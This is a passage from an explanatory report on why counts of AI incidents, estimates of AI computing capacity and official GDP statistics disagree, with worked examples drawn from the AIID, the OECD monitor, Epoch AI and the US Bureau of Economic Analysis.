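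The attack could easily appear more than once in the OECD's monitor. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI and METR published their investigations on 26 August, long after a four-day window would have closed. The monitor would then list a single incident only if its software matched the later stories to the same event.

Entries within one database also cover incidents of different sizes. Atherton's list has a single entry for Discord's automated moderation system, which wrongly banned more than 8,000 users. Another entry covers a scam network with 15,500 web domains. Yet two similar scams in Florida, in which fraudsters sent the owners of missing dogs AI-generated pictures of their pets, have separate entries. Each of these entries counts as one incident in an annual total.

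Paeth and colleagues, who include editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID), explain why no simple rule can determine what counts as one incident. Some harms have no clear beginning or end. For example, Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefits fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children ended up in foster care. An editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Disinformation campaigns raise a similar problem, because journalists often describe a whole campaign without separating the individual fakes.

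If a popular chatbot makes the same harmful mistake with thousands of users, a complete record would need thousands of nearly identical entries. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced variants to deal with this. Paeth and colleagues find harms to society as a whole hardest to compare with other incidents. For example, a recommendation algorithm may deepen inequality across a country without any single person being able to show that it harmed them. The AIID's editors still record such cases.

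### A comparison of labour incidents

In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) compared how the OECD's monitor and the AIID cover harm to workers, using data taken from both on 1 August 2024. He selected the OECD entries for the United States since January 2023 that listed workers as affected, which gave 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports.

The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched their reports for seven terms, such as "hiring" and "workplace". The search found 126 incidents. He checked these by hand and kept the 57 whose reports described harm or risk that AI had already caused to workers.

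Different selection rules explain part of the gap between 600 and 57. Ledford excluded speculative harms from the AIID set, but 35% of the OECD's worker incidents were labelled "future threat". Without those, about 390 OECD incidents remain, still nearly seven times 57. Using the same period for both sets would widen the gap again, because the AIID set covers all years and the OECD set only 19 months.

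The share of results that were about labour also depended on the search term. All 6 incidents that Ledford found with "scheduling" were about labour, compared with 11 of the 33 found with "compensation". He concludes that neither database makes labour incidents easy to retrieve, and that the databases' reliance on news may give some industries too much weight. Policymakers therefore cannot treat 600 or 57 as the number of times AI harmed workers.

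Repeating the OECD search today might not return 600 incidents either, because in November 2024 the OECD replaced its older classification software with language models and has been relabelling earlier entries with them.

### How to match entries and remove duplicates

Suppose database A lists 300 incidents for a year and database B lists 200. If 60 events appear in both, the databases contain 440 different incidents, not 500. Before looking for the shared events, an analyst removes entries that meet only one database's criteria, such as hazards, and limits both lists to events from the same period.

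Comparing every entry in one database with every entry in another is rarely practical. The AIID's 362 incidents and the OECD's 1,950 or so would make about 700,000 pairs. The analyst can start with entries that cite the same article, then look for the same companies, victims and places. Comparing only entries with similar dates saves work but can miss true matches. For example, a window of a few weeks would not connect an AIID entry dated June with the OECD's November entry for the Australian breach.

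Software can rank the remaining pairs by how similar their summaries are, and a person can decide the doubtful cases. Matching errors can leave duplicates in the total or remove real incidents from it. Some entries will not match one to one. A single AIID entry for a long disinformation campaign might correspond to a dozen OECD entries, so the analyst has to choose whether to count campaigns or individual fakes and apply that choice to both lists.

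A shared numbering system would save most of this effort. Cybersecurity has one, the CVE programme, which gives each known software vulnerability an identifier that companies and governments all use. In 2022, AIID founder McGregor and colleagues planned an incident identifier for the same purpose. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that the network of linked databases he had hoped for has not materialised.

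### Why the count for a past year keeps changing

Editors add some incidents long after they happened (back-filling), so the count for a given year depends on its vintage, the date it was published. Atherton lists 148 entries that the AIID gained between May and July 2026. By his dates, 91 of the events took place in 2026, 41 in 2025 and 12 in earlier years, including a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. The other 4 entries have no date.

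Those 41 entries alone would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 403, an increase of 11% from three months of editing. The actual total is probably higher, because the AI Incident Database (2026) reports another 109 entries added between February and April, many of them for incidents that the editors had missed.

Back-filling is also uneven. Fifteen of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. He warns that such clusters do not show how often harm occurs in a country. In the preceding three months he had searched news sources in the Balkans and the rest of south-eastern Europe. A ranking of countries by new entries would therefore mostly reflect where the editor had searched.

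According to Stanford HAI, the AIID recorded 55% more incidents in 2025 than in 2024. If both counts come from the same copy of the database, editors had an extra year to find incidents from 2024, so the true increase is probably larger. A fair comparison between years would use each year's count taken the same length of time after that year ended, for example six months.

Old versions of the data also stay in circulation. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) republishes the AIID series from an earlier AI Index. In March 2026 the page still had the April 2025 version, with a note that figures for past years may have changed since.

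### Estimating the incidents that both lists miss

The overlap between two lists can also help estimate how many incidents are in neither. Biologists use the technique, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and mark some fish in a lake, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has marks. For two incident lists the formula is

estimated total = (first list × second list) / overlap

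With the invented figures above, 60 of database B's 200 incidents, or 30%, are also in database A. If B is a fair sample of all incidents, A must contain about 30% of all incidents. The estimated total is therefore 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000, of which 560 are in neither database. With an overlap of this size, the standard error of the estimated total from chance alone is roughly 95.

The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Databases that rely on news violate this assumption, because a widely reported incident is more likely to enter both. In the next example, the true total is 1,000 incidents, 400 of them widely reported. Database A contains 60% of the widely reported incidents and 10% of the rest, while Database B contains 45% of the widely reported incidents and about 3% of the rest.

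| Incidents | True number | In A | In B | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely reported | 400 | 240 | 180 | 108 |
| Barely reported | 600 | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 110 |

Both lists are as long as before, but the overlap has grown from 60 to 110. The formula now gives 300 × 200 / 110, or about 545, little more than half the true number. The databases contain most of the famous incidents, but the large overlap wrongly suggests that they contain most incidents of any kind.

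An analyst who knows which incidents received wide coverage can apply the formula to each group separately. This gives 400 and 600, the correct numbers. But the estimate of 600 depends on two incidents that appear in both lists. With one match it would be 1,200, and with three it would be 400. Incidents that never reach the press cannot enter either list, so no calculation based on news can include them.

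Other problems push the estimate upwards. In the original example, an analyst who recognises only 48 of the 60 matches gets 1,250 instead of 1,000. The estimate also rises if one database covers mainly English-language news and the other covers the rest of the world, because the two will share few entries however thorough each is in its own area. The upward and downward errors may partly cancel, but nobody can tell by how much from the two lists alone. An estimate from the AIID and the OECD's monitor therefore could not safely be treated as a minimum.

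Ledford's figures cannot go into the formula, because his two sets cover different periods and the number of incidents that appear in both is unknown. A usable study would need a narrow type of incident, such as injuries from robotaxis in one country and year, and a second list that does not depend on journalists. Hospital records or insurance claims might work.

### More harm or more reporting?

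A database's annual count is the product of four things: how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, what share of the harm becomes public, and what share of the public cases the database captures. Suppose that AI causes harm at the same rate per use, but use grows by 40% and the share of harms that end up in the database grows by 11%. The count then rises by 55%, which matches the AIID's increase from 2024 to 2025. Total harm still rises by 40%.

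Media attention has probably contributed to the increase. TIME attributes part of the rise in the AIID's numbers to greater coverage. The OECD reports that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be receiving more attention. Using a share corrects for the growing volume of AI news but does not measure risk per use. For example, the share would fall if newspapers published more stories about AI companies' stock prices, even if AI were no safer.

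The same caution applies to types of harm. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some account for a growing share of coverage and others a shrinking one. A theme's share can shrink even when its number of incidents rises.

Stanford HAI points out that both databases show a sharp increase. This is weaker confirmation than two independent sources would give, because both databases draw on news reports and a change in journalists' interest would affect both. The chapter also includes a survey, which the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey, that does not rely on news reports. The share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

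The survey suggests that incidents became more frequent in organisations that already had them, without spreading to a larger share of organisations. But respondents may not know about all incidents or may prefer not to admit them, and the survey excludes China. It also covers incidents inside organisations, so it provides little information about scams against private individuals, which make up a large part of the AIID's recent entries.

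### What mandatory reporting would change

Companies that develop or use AI often know about failures that the press never reports. McGregor argues that they have little reason to share them, because a written record of harm can become evidence in a lawsuit. Many instead collect complaints and bug reports, which can serve a similar purpose without being called "incidents".

A legal duty to report could bring some of these cases to light. In July 2025, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reported that only China and the European Union had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI. California has since passed SB 53, which also requires some reports. McGregor notes that the European and Californian rules cover only the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that the infrastructure to collect and analyse reports on a large scale does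 not yet exist. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define types of incident and create a path to federal reporting.

Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US aviation authority's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added details to another 7% that duplicated reports from elsewhere. Duplicates are useful here because the authority can match them and combine what each reporter knew.

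Penalties can make reporting less complete. Wei and Heim explain that people who fear a fine are less likely to volunteer information to a regulator, and that reporting systems rarely support both learning and punishment. They suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two. A regulator with strong powers could therefore receive reliable reports of the severe cases that the law covers but few reports of near misses.

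Mandatory reports would at least provide a list of incidents that is not compiled from press coverage. An analyst could match it against the news-based databases to see how many serious incidents journalists had missed. The two lists would still not be fully independent, because a company may be more likely to file a report once a newspaper has the story.

The new counts would also need their own series. They would probably rise steeply in the first years as companies learned what the law required, even if the amount of harm stayed the same. Any later change in the threshold for a "serious" incident would break the series again.

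## How are conflicting estimates of AI computing capacity handled?

Estimates of AI computing capacity, unlike incident counts, have no published entries to match, and estimates based on electricity, spending and sales differ somewhat. Epoch AI, which produces the estimates discussed here, usually relies on the method with the most direct evidence and uses the others as checks. If the results still differ, it widens its uncertainty interval or leaves the difference unresolved.

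### Sold, owned, operating and used

Some apparent conflicts arise because the figures count chips at different stages. For Google, the stages are far apart. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, are:

| Stage | What it includes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sold | All chips delivered to customers, running or not | about 20 million, worldwide |
| Owned | Chips that belong to one company, whoever uses them | 4.98 million, Google |
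| Operating | Owned chips that are up and running | 3.42 million, Google |
| Used | Operating chips available to one developer | 1.58 million, Google DeepMind |

The weakest step is estimating how many of the operating chips DeepMind uses. Google's finance chief said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but some of that half runs DeepMind's own models for business customers. Google hasn't published how it divides the rest. Epoch AI estimates DeepMind's share of the operating chips at 46%, largely by judgement, and its 90% interval for DeepMind is 1.01 to 2.55 million.

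OpenAI and Anthropic use a lot of compute but own almost none of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so adding OpenAI's compute to Microsoft's and Oracle's counts many chips twice. A chip that a developer rents and leaves idle still counts as used.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts each chip to H100 equivalents by dividing its rated number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. This is a simplification, because chips with the same rating can perform differently in practice. For example, running a model also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Two analysts could therefore agree on every chip and still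 report different growth rates, if one measured compute capacity and the other measured the capacity to run agents.

### The training compute of one model

Computing capacity is the number of operations a company's chips can perform per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, and laws with compute thresholds usually refer to this total. Analysts estimate training compute in two ways.

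One way is to count the operations from the size of the model and its training data. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the data, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training program works out how to adjust the parameters. This gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The other way starts from the hardware:

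training compute = chips × seconds × rated speed × utilisation

Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Counting operations from these figures gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the company used 16,000 H100s for 70 days at 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips achieved 40% of their rated 16-bit speed of about 990 trillion operations per second, the hardware calculation gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. The results differ by about 6%, and because the two calculations share no inputs, their agreement is evidence that the estimates are about right.

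Each calculation has its own weak points. Developers often keep the number of parameters and the amount of data secret. Many models also use only some of their parameters for each token, so entering the full number makes the count too high. In the hardware calculation, utilisation is often a guess, and lowering it from 40% to 30% reduces the result to 2.9 × 10²⁵. Using the chip's 8-bit speed for a model trained in 16-bit arithmetic gives about twice the right answer. The hardware calculation may also include time lost to failed or repeated work, which the count leaves out. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2024), the confidence ratings in its database of models correspond to 90% intervals around the estimated values.

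A company's total computing capacity is weak evidence of how much compute it used to train any one model. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000. OpenAI used roughly half of its 2025 compute to serve customers and the rest for research and development, which includes many experiments besides the final training runs.

### From OpenAI's electricity to H100 equivalents

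OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures with a simulation that draws every uncertain input at random many times, then reports the median result and the range that contains the middle 90%. For the end of 2025, the steps are:

1. Start from 1,900 megawatts and allow for rounding of up to 50 megawatts either way.
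2. Decide what the power figure covers. Epoch AI assumes a 90% chance that it means IT equipment only and a 10% chance that it means the whole facility, including cooling. In that case the IT power is lower by a factor of 1.1 to 1.7.
3. Allow for errors in OpenAI's own total, with a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The median IT power is now 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.
4. Divide the power among types of chip. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's new chips each year match the mix that Nvidia sold, after a delay for installation of between half a quarter and two quarters.
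5. Turn the power into chips. With its share of the server, an H100 draws 1,275 watts and a GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws 1,833. Other IT equipment adds about 14%.
6. Convert the chips into H100 equivalents, with each GB200 counting as 2.53, and add them up. The result is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

The delay in step 4 matters because Blackwell chips provide more compute from the same electricity. With the figures above, a megawatt supports about 690 H100 equivalents if the chips are H100s and about 1,210 if they are GB200s. A longer delay means fewer Blackwell chips for OpenAI, and so less compute from the same power. If OpenAI received its Blackwell chips earlier than Nvidia's average customer, the estimate is too low.

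The choice in step 2 has the largest effect. If OpenAI's figure covers whole facilities, the company had just over 1 million H100 equivalents, which Epoch AI considers surprisingly low.

### The same quantity from OpenAI's spending

OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Epoch AI first estimates the rate of spending on 31 December of each year, because a year's total does not show how much capacity the company had on that date. If spending grew smoothly, the two totals imply a rate of about $10 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24 billion a year at the end of 2025. Epoch AI then divides each rate by the hourly price of an H100 equivalent and by the 8,760 hours in a year to get the number of H100 equivalents.

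| Date | From power (90% interval) | From spending (90% interval) | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 0.8 |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) | 0.2 |

Both pairs pass the consistency test, with ratios far below the threshold of 2. The 2024 result isn't very informative, because the intervals are so wide that the spending estimate would have had to reach about 700,000 to fail.

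Estimates based on power and on spending disagree more about growth than about the amount of compute in either year. OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 according to the power figures and 3.2-fold according to the spending figures. The spending estimate is higher at the end of 2024 and lower a year later, so the errors add up when an analyst divides one year's estimate by the other's.

Epoch AI keeps the estimate based on power capacity instead of averaging it with the one based on spending. OpenAI disclosed its power capacity for the exact dates needed, while the spending method needs further assumptions about prices and growth within the year. An average weighted by precision would hardly change the level, giving about 404,000 for 2024 and 1.70 million for 2025.

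Keeping the spending estimate separate also lets it serve as a check, since nobody can test an average against figures it already includes. For example, if OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts cover whole facilities, the result is just over 1 million, which is below the spending interval's lower bound of 1.14 million. This supports the assumption that OpenAI meant IT power.

Comparing the two estimates doesn't show whether to include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. OpenAI's power and spending figures probably both leave these chips out, so the two estimates would agree even if leaving them out were a mistake. Epoch AI's high estimate is that these chips would add about 25%.

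### Anthropic's 42% and 75%

For Anthropic, the power and spending figures are further apart. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud services in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, but its power capacity at the end of the year was 1.4 gigawatts according to OpenAI's memo to investors, or about 75% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI bases its estimate on the memo but allows for anything between 1.0 and 1.9 gigawatts. This gives an estimate of 1.19 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million.

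If Anthropic had only 42% of OpenAI's power, it would have had about 0.8 gigawatts, which looks too low. Epoch AI estimates that the campus Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which draw about 0.6 gigawatts. A site in Mississippi that is probably also Anthropic's would add more than 0.25 gigawatts at the same efficiency. Together, the two sites exceed 0.8 gigawatts, not counting the Nvidia and Google chips that Anthropic rents. These figures are also estimates, but they come from individual data centres rather than from the memo.

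The 42% therefore needs an explanation. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, which became public after Epoch AI made its estimate, now allows a rough test of some of the explanations Epoch AI suggested.

Anthropic's spending grew quickly in late 2025, which explains part of the gap. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026) puts the company's 2025 spending on compute and infrastructure at $7.33 billion, up from the $6.8 billion reported earlier, which raises the ratio to 45%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives $2.33 billion for the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. Anthropic therefore spent about $5 billion in the second half of 2025, more than twice as much as in the first. If spending grew smoothly between the half-years, Anthropic was spending at a rate of around $13 billion a year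 at the end of December, when OpenAI's rate was probably $24 to 27 billion. The higher figure accounts for the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026. Anthropic was thus spending roughly half as much as OpenAI at the date of the power figures.

Cheaper chips could account for most of the rest. Anthropic would have to pay about a third less per megawatt to have three quarters of OpenAI's power for half the money. This is plausible because Anthropic relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's own chips, whose prices do not include Nvidia's profit margin. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a TPUv7 costs its owner 44% less per hour than a GB200 with similar specifications. But Google may not pass the whole saving on to customers, and about half of Anthropic's capacity at the time was Amazon's Trainium2, which the estimate does not cover.

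Differences in power efficiency have little effect on the comparison between Anthropic and OpenAI. Trainium2 provides about 754 H100 equivalents per megawatt, and the rest of Anthropic's chips provide about 977. Anthropic's whole fleet averages 865, close to the roughly 890 that Epoch AI's figures imply for OpenAI. Converting power into compute lowers Anthropic's share by only 2 or 3 percentage points.

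Differences in accounting could widen or narrow the discrepancy. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to run its models for their own customers, about 10% of its total compute, but OpenAI did not pay Microsoft for the equivalent. Removing that 10% would lower Anthropic's spending ratio from 42% to 38% and widen the discrepancy. But OpenAI may have counted only IT power for itself and whole-facility power for Anthropic. If facilities use 1.2 times as much power as their IT equipment, Anthropic's 1.4 gigawatts would equal about 1.17 gigawatts of IT power, or 61% of OpenAI's.

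OpenAI also had a reason to make Anthropic look small in the memo. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, reports that the subject line was "Compute is the ballgame" and that OpenAI described its own growth as "materially ahead and widening". If OpenAI understated Anthropic's capacity, the real figure was above 1.4 gigawatts and even further above what Anthropic's spending suggests. Such a bias therefore cannot explain the gap, although OpenAI may have overestimated a competitor whose contracts it could not see.

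Late growth and cheaper chips together could explain why the two ratios differ, even if both are correct. However, the calculation uses smoothed spending rates and a price difference that nobody outside the companies can verify, so it shows only that the ratios are compatible.

Anthropic's growth is harder to measure than its size. No power figure exists for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimated that year from spending and got 209,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000. Dividing the power-based estimate of 1.19 million by 209,000 gives 5.7-fold growth, but some of that may come from the change of method. For OpenAI, the same change of method, from spending in 2024 to power in 2025, would give 3.4-fold growth, while using power for both years gives 4.5-fold.

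### Chips sold and chips running

By the end of 2025, customers worldwide had bought chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Nobody counted how many of these were running. Epoch AI's estimates of 16 million and 12 million running are the sales totals from one and two quarters earlier, to allow for the delay in installation. The gap between chips sold and chips running therefore comes from an assumption about that delay, not from a disagreement between two sources.

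There is little evidence about the delay in installing AI chips. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said it needed about three months to install hardware, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months. These delays matter a lot because the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so a large share of all chips was only a few months old.

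Applying a single typical delay to every chip can also give a misleading estimate. Epoch AI gives an extreme example in which two thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest start running almost immediately. If sales had tripled from 6.7 million to 20 million, about 11 million chips would be running, made up of all the chips from the previous year and a third of the new ones. An analyst who applied the one-year delay to every chip would count only 6.7 million.

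Each company's share depends on which total is used. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100 equivalents are 9% of the chips sold, 11% of the chips running if they start one quarter after sale, and 15% if they start two quarters after sale. The 9% figure understates OpenAI's share of working compute because it compares chips in use with a total that may include chips not yet running.

### Why "everyone else" is a remainder

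Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of computing capacity for five developers at the end of 2025, in millions of H100 equivalents: 1.74 for OpenAI, 1.58 for Google DeepMind, 1.19 for Anthropic, 1.00 for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.62 for SpaceXAI. These add up to about 6.1 million, which leaves about 10 million for everyone else if 16 million were running worldwide, or about 6 million if 12 million were.

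The estimate for everyone else therefore falls by 40%, even though there is no new information about these users. It is calculated by subtracting the five estimates from the world total, so an error in any of those figures changes it. If DeepMind used 2.55 million, the top of its interval, everyone else would have about 1 million less. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown but names likely users, such as smaller developers, people running open models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements at companies like Meta.

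UK statisticians measured both of the country's jobs counts, so they could publish the unexplained difference between them. For AI chips, however, the users' total always equals the world total, because the figure for "everyone else" is calculated by subtracting the known users from the world total. The comparison could reveal a discrepancy only if someone measured the remaining users separately, for example through a survey of cloud companies.

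Errors in such a category can be hard to detect. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its data on chip owners describes a correction made in April. Epoch AI had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which inflated both that category and the overall total by around 1 million H100 equivalents, or about 5%. Readers could not have found the error from the "Other" figure alone, because they had nothing to compare it with. They could compare the overall total with the separate database of chip sales, and the two matched after the correction.

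Epoch AI warns that the uncertainty intervals for two companies' Nvidia chip counts can overlap even when it is clear which company has more. Both intervals include uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and if the estimate of that total is too high, both companies' estimates are too high. A consistency test that only checks for overlap is therefore too lenient for such pairs.

### Nvidia's own count and later revisions

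The total for chips sold depends mostly on Nvidia, which rarely publishes how many it ships. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to infer the number from revenue. Analysts take Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing, divide it among the types of chip using the company's comments to investors, and divide each part by an estimated price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also given totals for two generations of chips up to October 2025, excluding China, so the model can be compared with them:

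| Chips | Revenue model | Nvidia | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 4 million | +8% |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 3 million | −15% |
| Both, as a number of chips | 6.84 million | 7 million | −2% |
| Both, in H100 equivalents | 10.7 million | 11.6 million | −7% |

The last row counts every Blackwell chip as 2.53 H100s. The model's errors nearly cancel in the number of chips but not in computing power, because it includes too few of the more powerful chips. Epoch AI says it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper or set its Blackwell prices slightly too high. It decided not to resolve the difference fully because the results are close and its model also has to cover chips and periods for which Nvidia gives no totals.

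The close match for Hopper is weaker confirmation than it looks. In January, Epoch AI fixed a programming error that had made Nvidia's prices too high, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for chip sales. With the lower prices, the model's estimate of H100s and H200s exceeded the number Nvidia appeared to have disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions and ended up with almost the same total as before. Adjusting the estimate towards Nvidia's figure is sensible, but the estimate can then no longer serve as an independent check on that figure.

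In March 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed its volumes. Epoch AI had inferred the earlier number from the data centres Amazon had built for Anthropic. Most intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the median. The old Trainium2 figure was 1.8 times the new one, so an interval of typical width around the old figure would not have included the new one.

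In January, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the total computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%, although its estimate of the number of chips rose by only about 5%. It had concluded that Google switched to newer, faster chips sooner than Epoch AI had assumed.

A later estimate can be higher because it covers a longer period, rather than because earlier figures were revised. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the 15 million total in January, and by May Epoch AI was using about 20 million. The Nvidia data behind the January figure probably ended in October 2025, and the May estimate for the end of September 2025 was about 16 million. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from one more quarter of sales.

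Changelogs can also miss changes. On 9 September 2026, Epoch AI put SpaceXAI's capacity at 615,000 H100 equivalents (interval 551,000 to 700,000), while its documentation gives 635,000 (interval 587,000 to 787,000). Random variation between simulations cannot explain the difference, because the documentation assumes at least 554,000 in SpaceXAI's largest data centres alone, which is already above the lower bound of 551,000. The two pages must use different versions of the model, yet the changelog for Epoch AI's users data lists only the first release, on 3 September. Anyone who quotes one of these figures should record the page and the date on which they read it.

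## How do official statistics publish estimates that do not agree?

For decades, national statisticians have had written conventions for what to do when two methods give different results, while outside analysts who estimate AI computing capacity decide for themselves. The best-known conventions are in the System of National Accounts, the manual most countries follow when they calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a period.

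The manual defines GDP in three ways. Statisticians can add up what producers make, less what they use up in making it; what households, companies and governments spend on final products; or the incomes that production generates. By definition the three totals are equal, but each relies on different surveys and tax records, and an error in any one source makes at least two of the totals differ.

Suppose that an office arrives at 1,000 from production and 1,012 from spending. It has three ways to publish this:

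- Publish the discrepancy. The office prints both totals and adds a line of −12 to the spending side, so that both columns end at 1,000.
- Adjust the data. The statisticians look for the likely errors, change the figures until everything adds up, and print a single total, perhaps 1,004.
- Publish parallel series. The office prints 1,000 and 1,012 as two estimates of GDP and leaves users to choose.

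The *System of National Accounts 2008* (2009), which the United Nations issued with four other international bodies, describes the first two approaches and leaves the choice to each office. An office that publishes a discrepancy usually attaches it to the total it considers least accurate, which gives users some idea of how reliable the data are. An office that removes the discrepancy looks for the errors mainly with a supply and use table, which compares how much of each product the economy produced or imported with how much it used or exported. If the country seems to have used more steel than it had, the statisticians check the steel figures. The IMF's *Editing Procedures*, a chapter of its manual on quarterly accounts, also recommends the annual supply and use tables for resolving gaps in quarterly GDP.

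The United Nations' *Summarizing, integrating and balancing the accounts*, a draft chapter for the manual's 2025 edition, also gives no rule for choosing. It describes full consistency as the ideal but says countries don't reach it in practice. Statisticians weigh the quality of their sources, discuss why the figures differ and adjust them, often several times. The draft also describes the third convention, in which some countries publish separate estimates of GDP from production and from spending, and sometimes one from income too. If a discrepancy is consistently positive or consistently negative for some part of the economy, the draft says statisticians should keep researching the cause. Seven respondents commented on the chapter and none raised an issue that required a change, according to the United Nations' *Report on the Outcome of the Global Consultation*.

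Publishing the discrepancy used to be a practice of English-speaking countries. *Discrepancies Between Quarterly GDP Estimates* (1997) found that, of the OECD members that published quarterly GDP, five published it with discrepancies: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

Some countries publish no discrepancy because they lack the data to calculate GDP a second way. They may know GDP from production, along with government spending, investment and trade in goods, and get household consumption by subtracting these from GDP. The accounts then balance because household consumption is a remainder, like "everyone else" among the users of AI chips. If nobody recorded the country's imports of services, household consumption comes out too low by that amount. The United Nations therefore advises users of accounts without a discrepancy to find out how the statistical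 office eliminated it.

### US output measured twice

The United States publishes two totals for its economy and the discrepancy between them. Its Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates GDP from spending and gross domestic income (GDI) from income. A $30 haircut adds $30 to both. The $30 in GDI might be $20 in wages, $2 in tax and $8 in profit for the salon.

The two calculations hardly share any data. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, GDP relies on sources such as surveys of retailers and service companies, while GDI relies on payroll records, companies' financial reports and state tax collections. The statistical discrepancy is GDP minus GDI, so it is positive when BEA finds more spending than income. BEA adds it to the income side.

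Placing the discrepancy on the income side (GDI) fits the convention of attaching it to the weaker total. Comprehensive data make up a larger share of the sources for BEA's early GDP estimates than for its early GDI estimates. Data on profits and interest arrive late, so BEA usually publishes GDI one release after GDP, or two releases after for the fourth quarter. BEA has also revised GDI more. For quarters from 1999 to 2022, it revised annualised growth between the third and latest estimates by an average of 1.26 percentage points for GDP and 1.91 for GDI.

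The weaker total can still be the better guide at an important moment. In December 2008, GDP showed the economy still growing in early 2008, while GDI had been slightly declining. The committee that dates American recessions cited GDI, along with payroll figures, when it placed the peak in the last quarter of 2007. BEA later revised GDP down towards the early GDI figures, but it lowered GDI as well:

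| Output in the third quarter of 2008 (first quarter of 2006 = 100) | As published in December 2008 | As published in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 104.4 | 103.1 |
| GDI | 102.0 | 100.3 |
| Gap | 2.4 | 2.8 |

After more than sixteen years of better data, the GDP and GDI totals had both changed and the gap between them was slightly wider. If a statistical office had suppressed GDI in 2008 because it was the less reliable series, it would have withheld the best early evidence of the recession.

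Ignoring its sign, the discrepancy has averaged 0.8% of GDP since 1947 and ranged from almost nothing to 2.7%. It tends to keep the same sign for years. DBnomics' *Statistical discrepancy (line 24)*, an archived copy of BEA's annual series, has a positive discrepancy in every year from 1983 to 1997 and a negative one in every year from 1998 to 2006. Independent random errors would hardly ever produce such runs, so at least one of the totals must contain errors that last for years.

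A discrepancy between GDP and GDI that is small compared with GDP can still be large compared with GDP growth. GDP minus GDI went from −$210 billion in 2006 to +$191 billion in 2008, so GDP grew by about $400 billion more than GDI in two years. That difference was almost 3% of the economy, which is more than the economy usually grows in a year.

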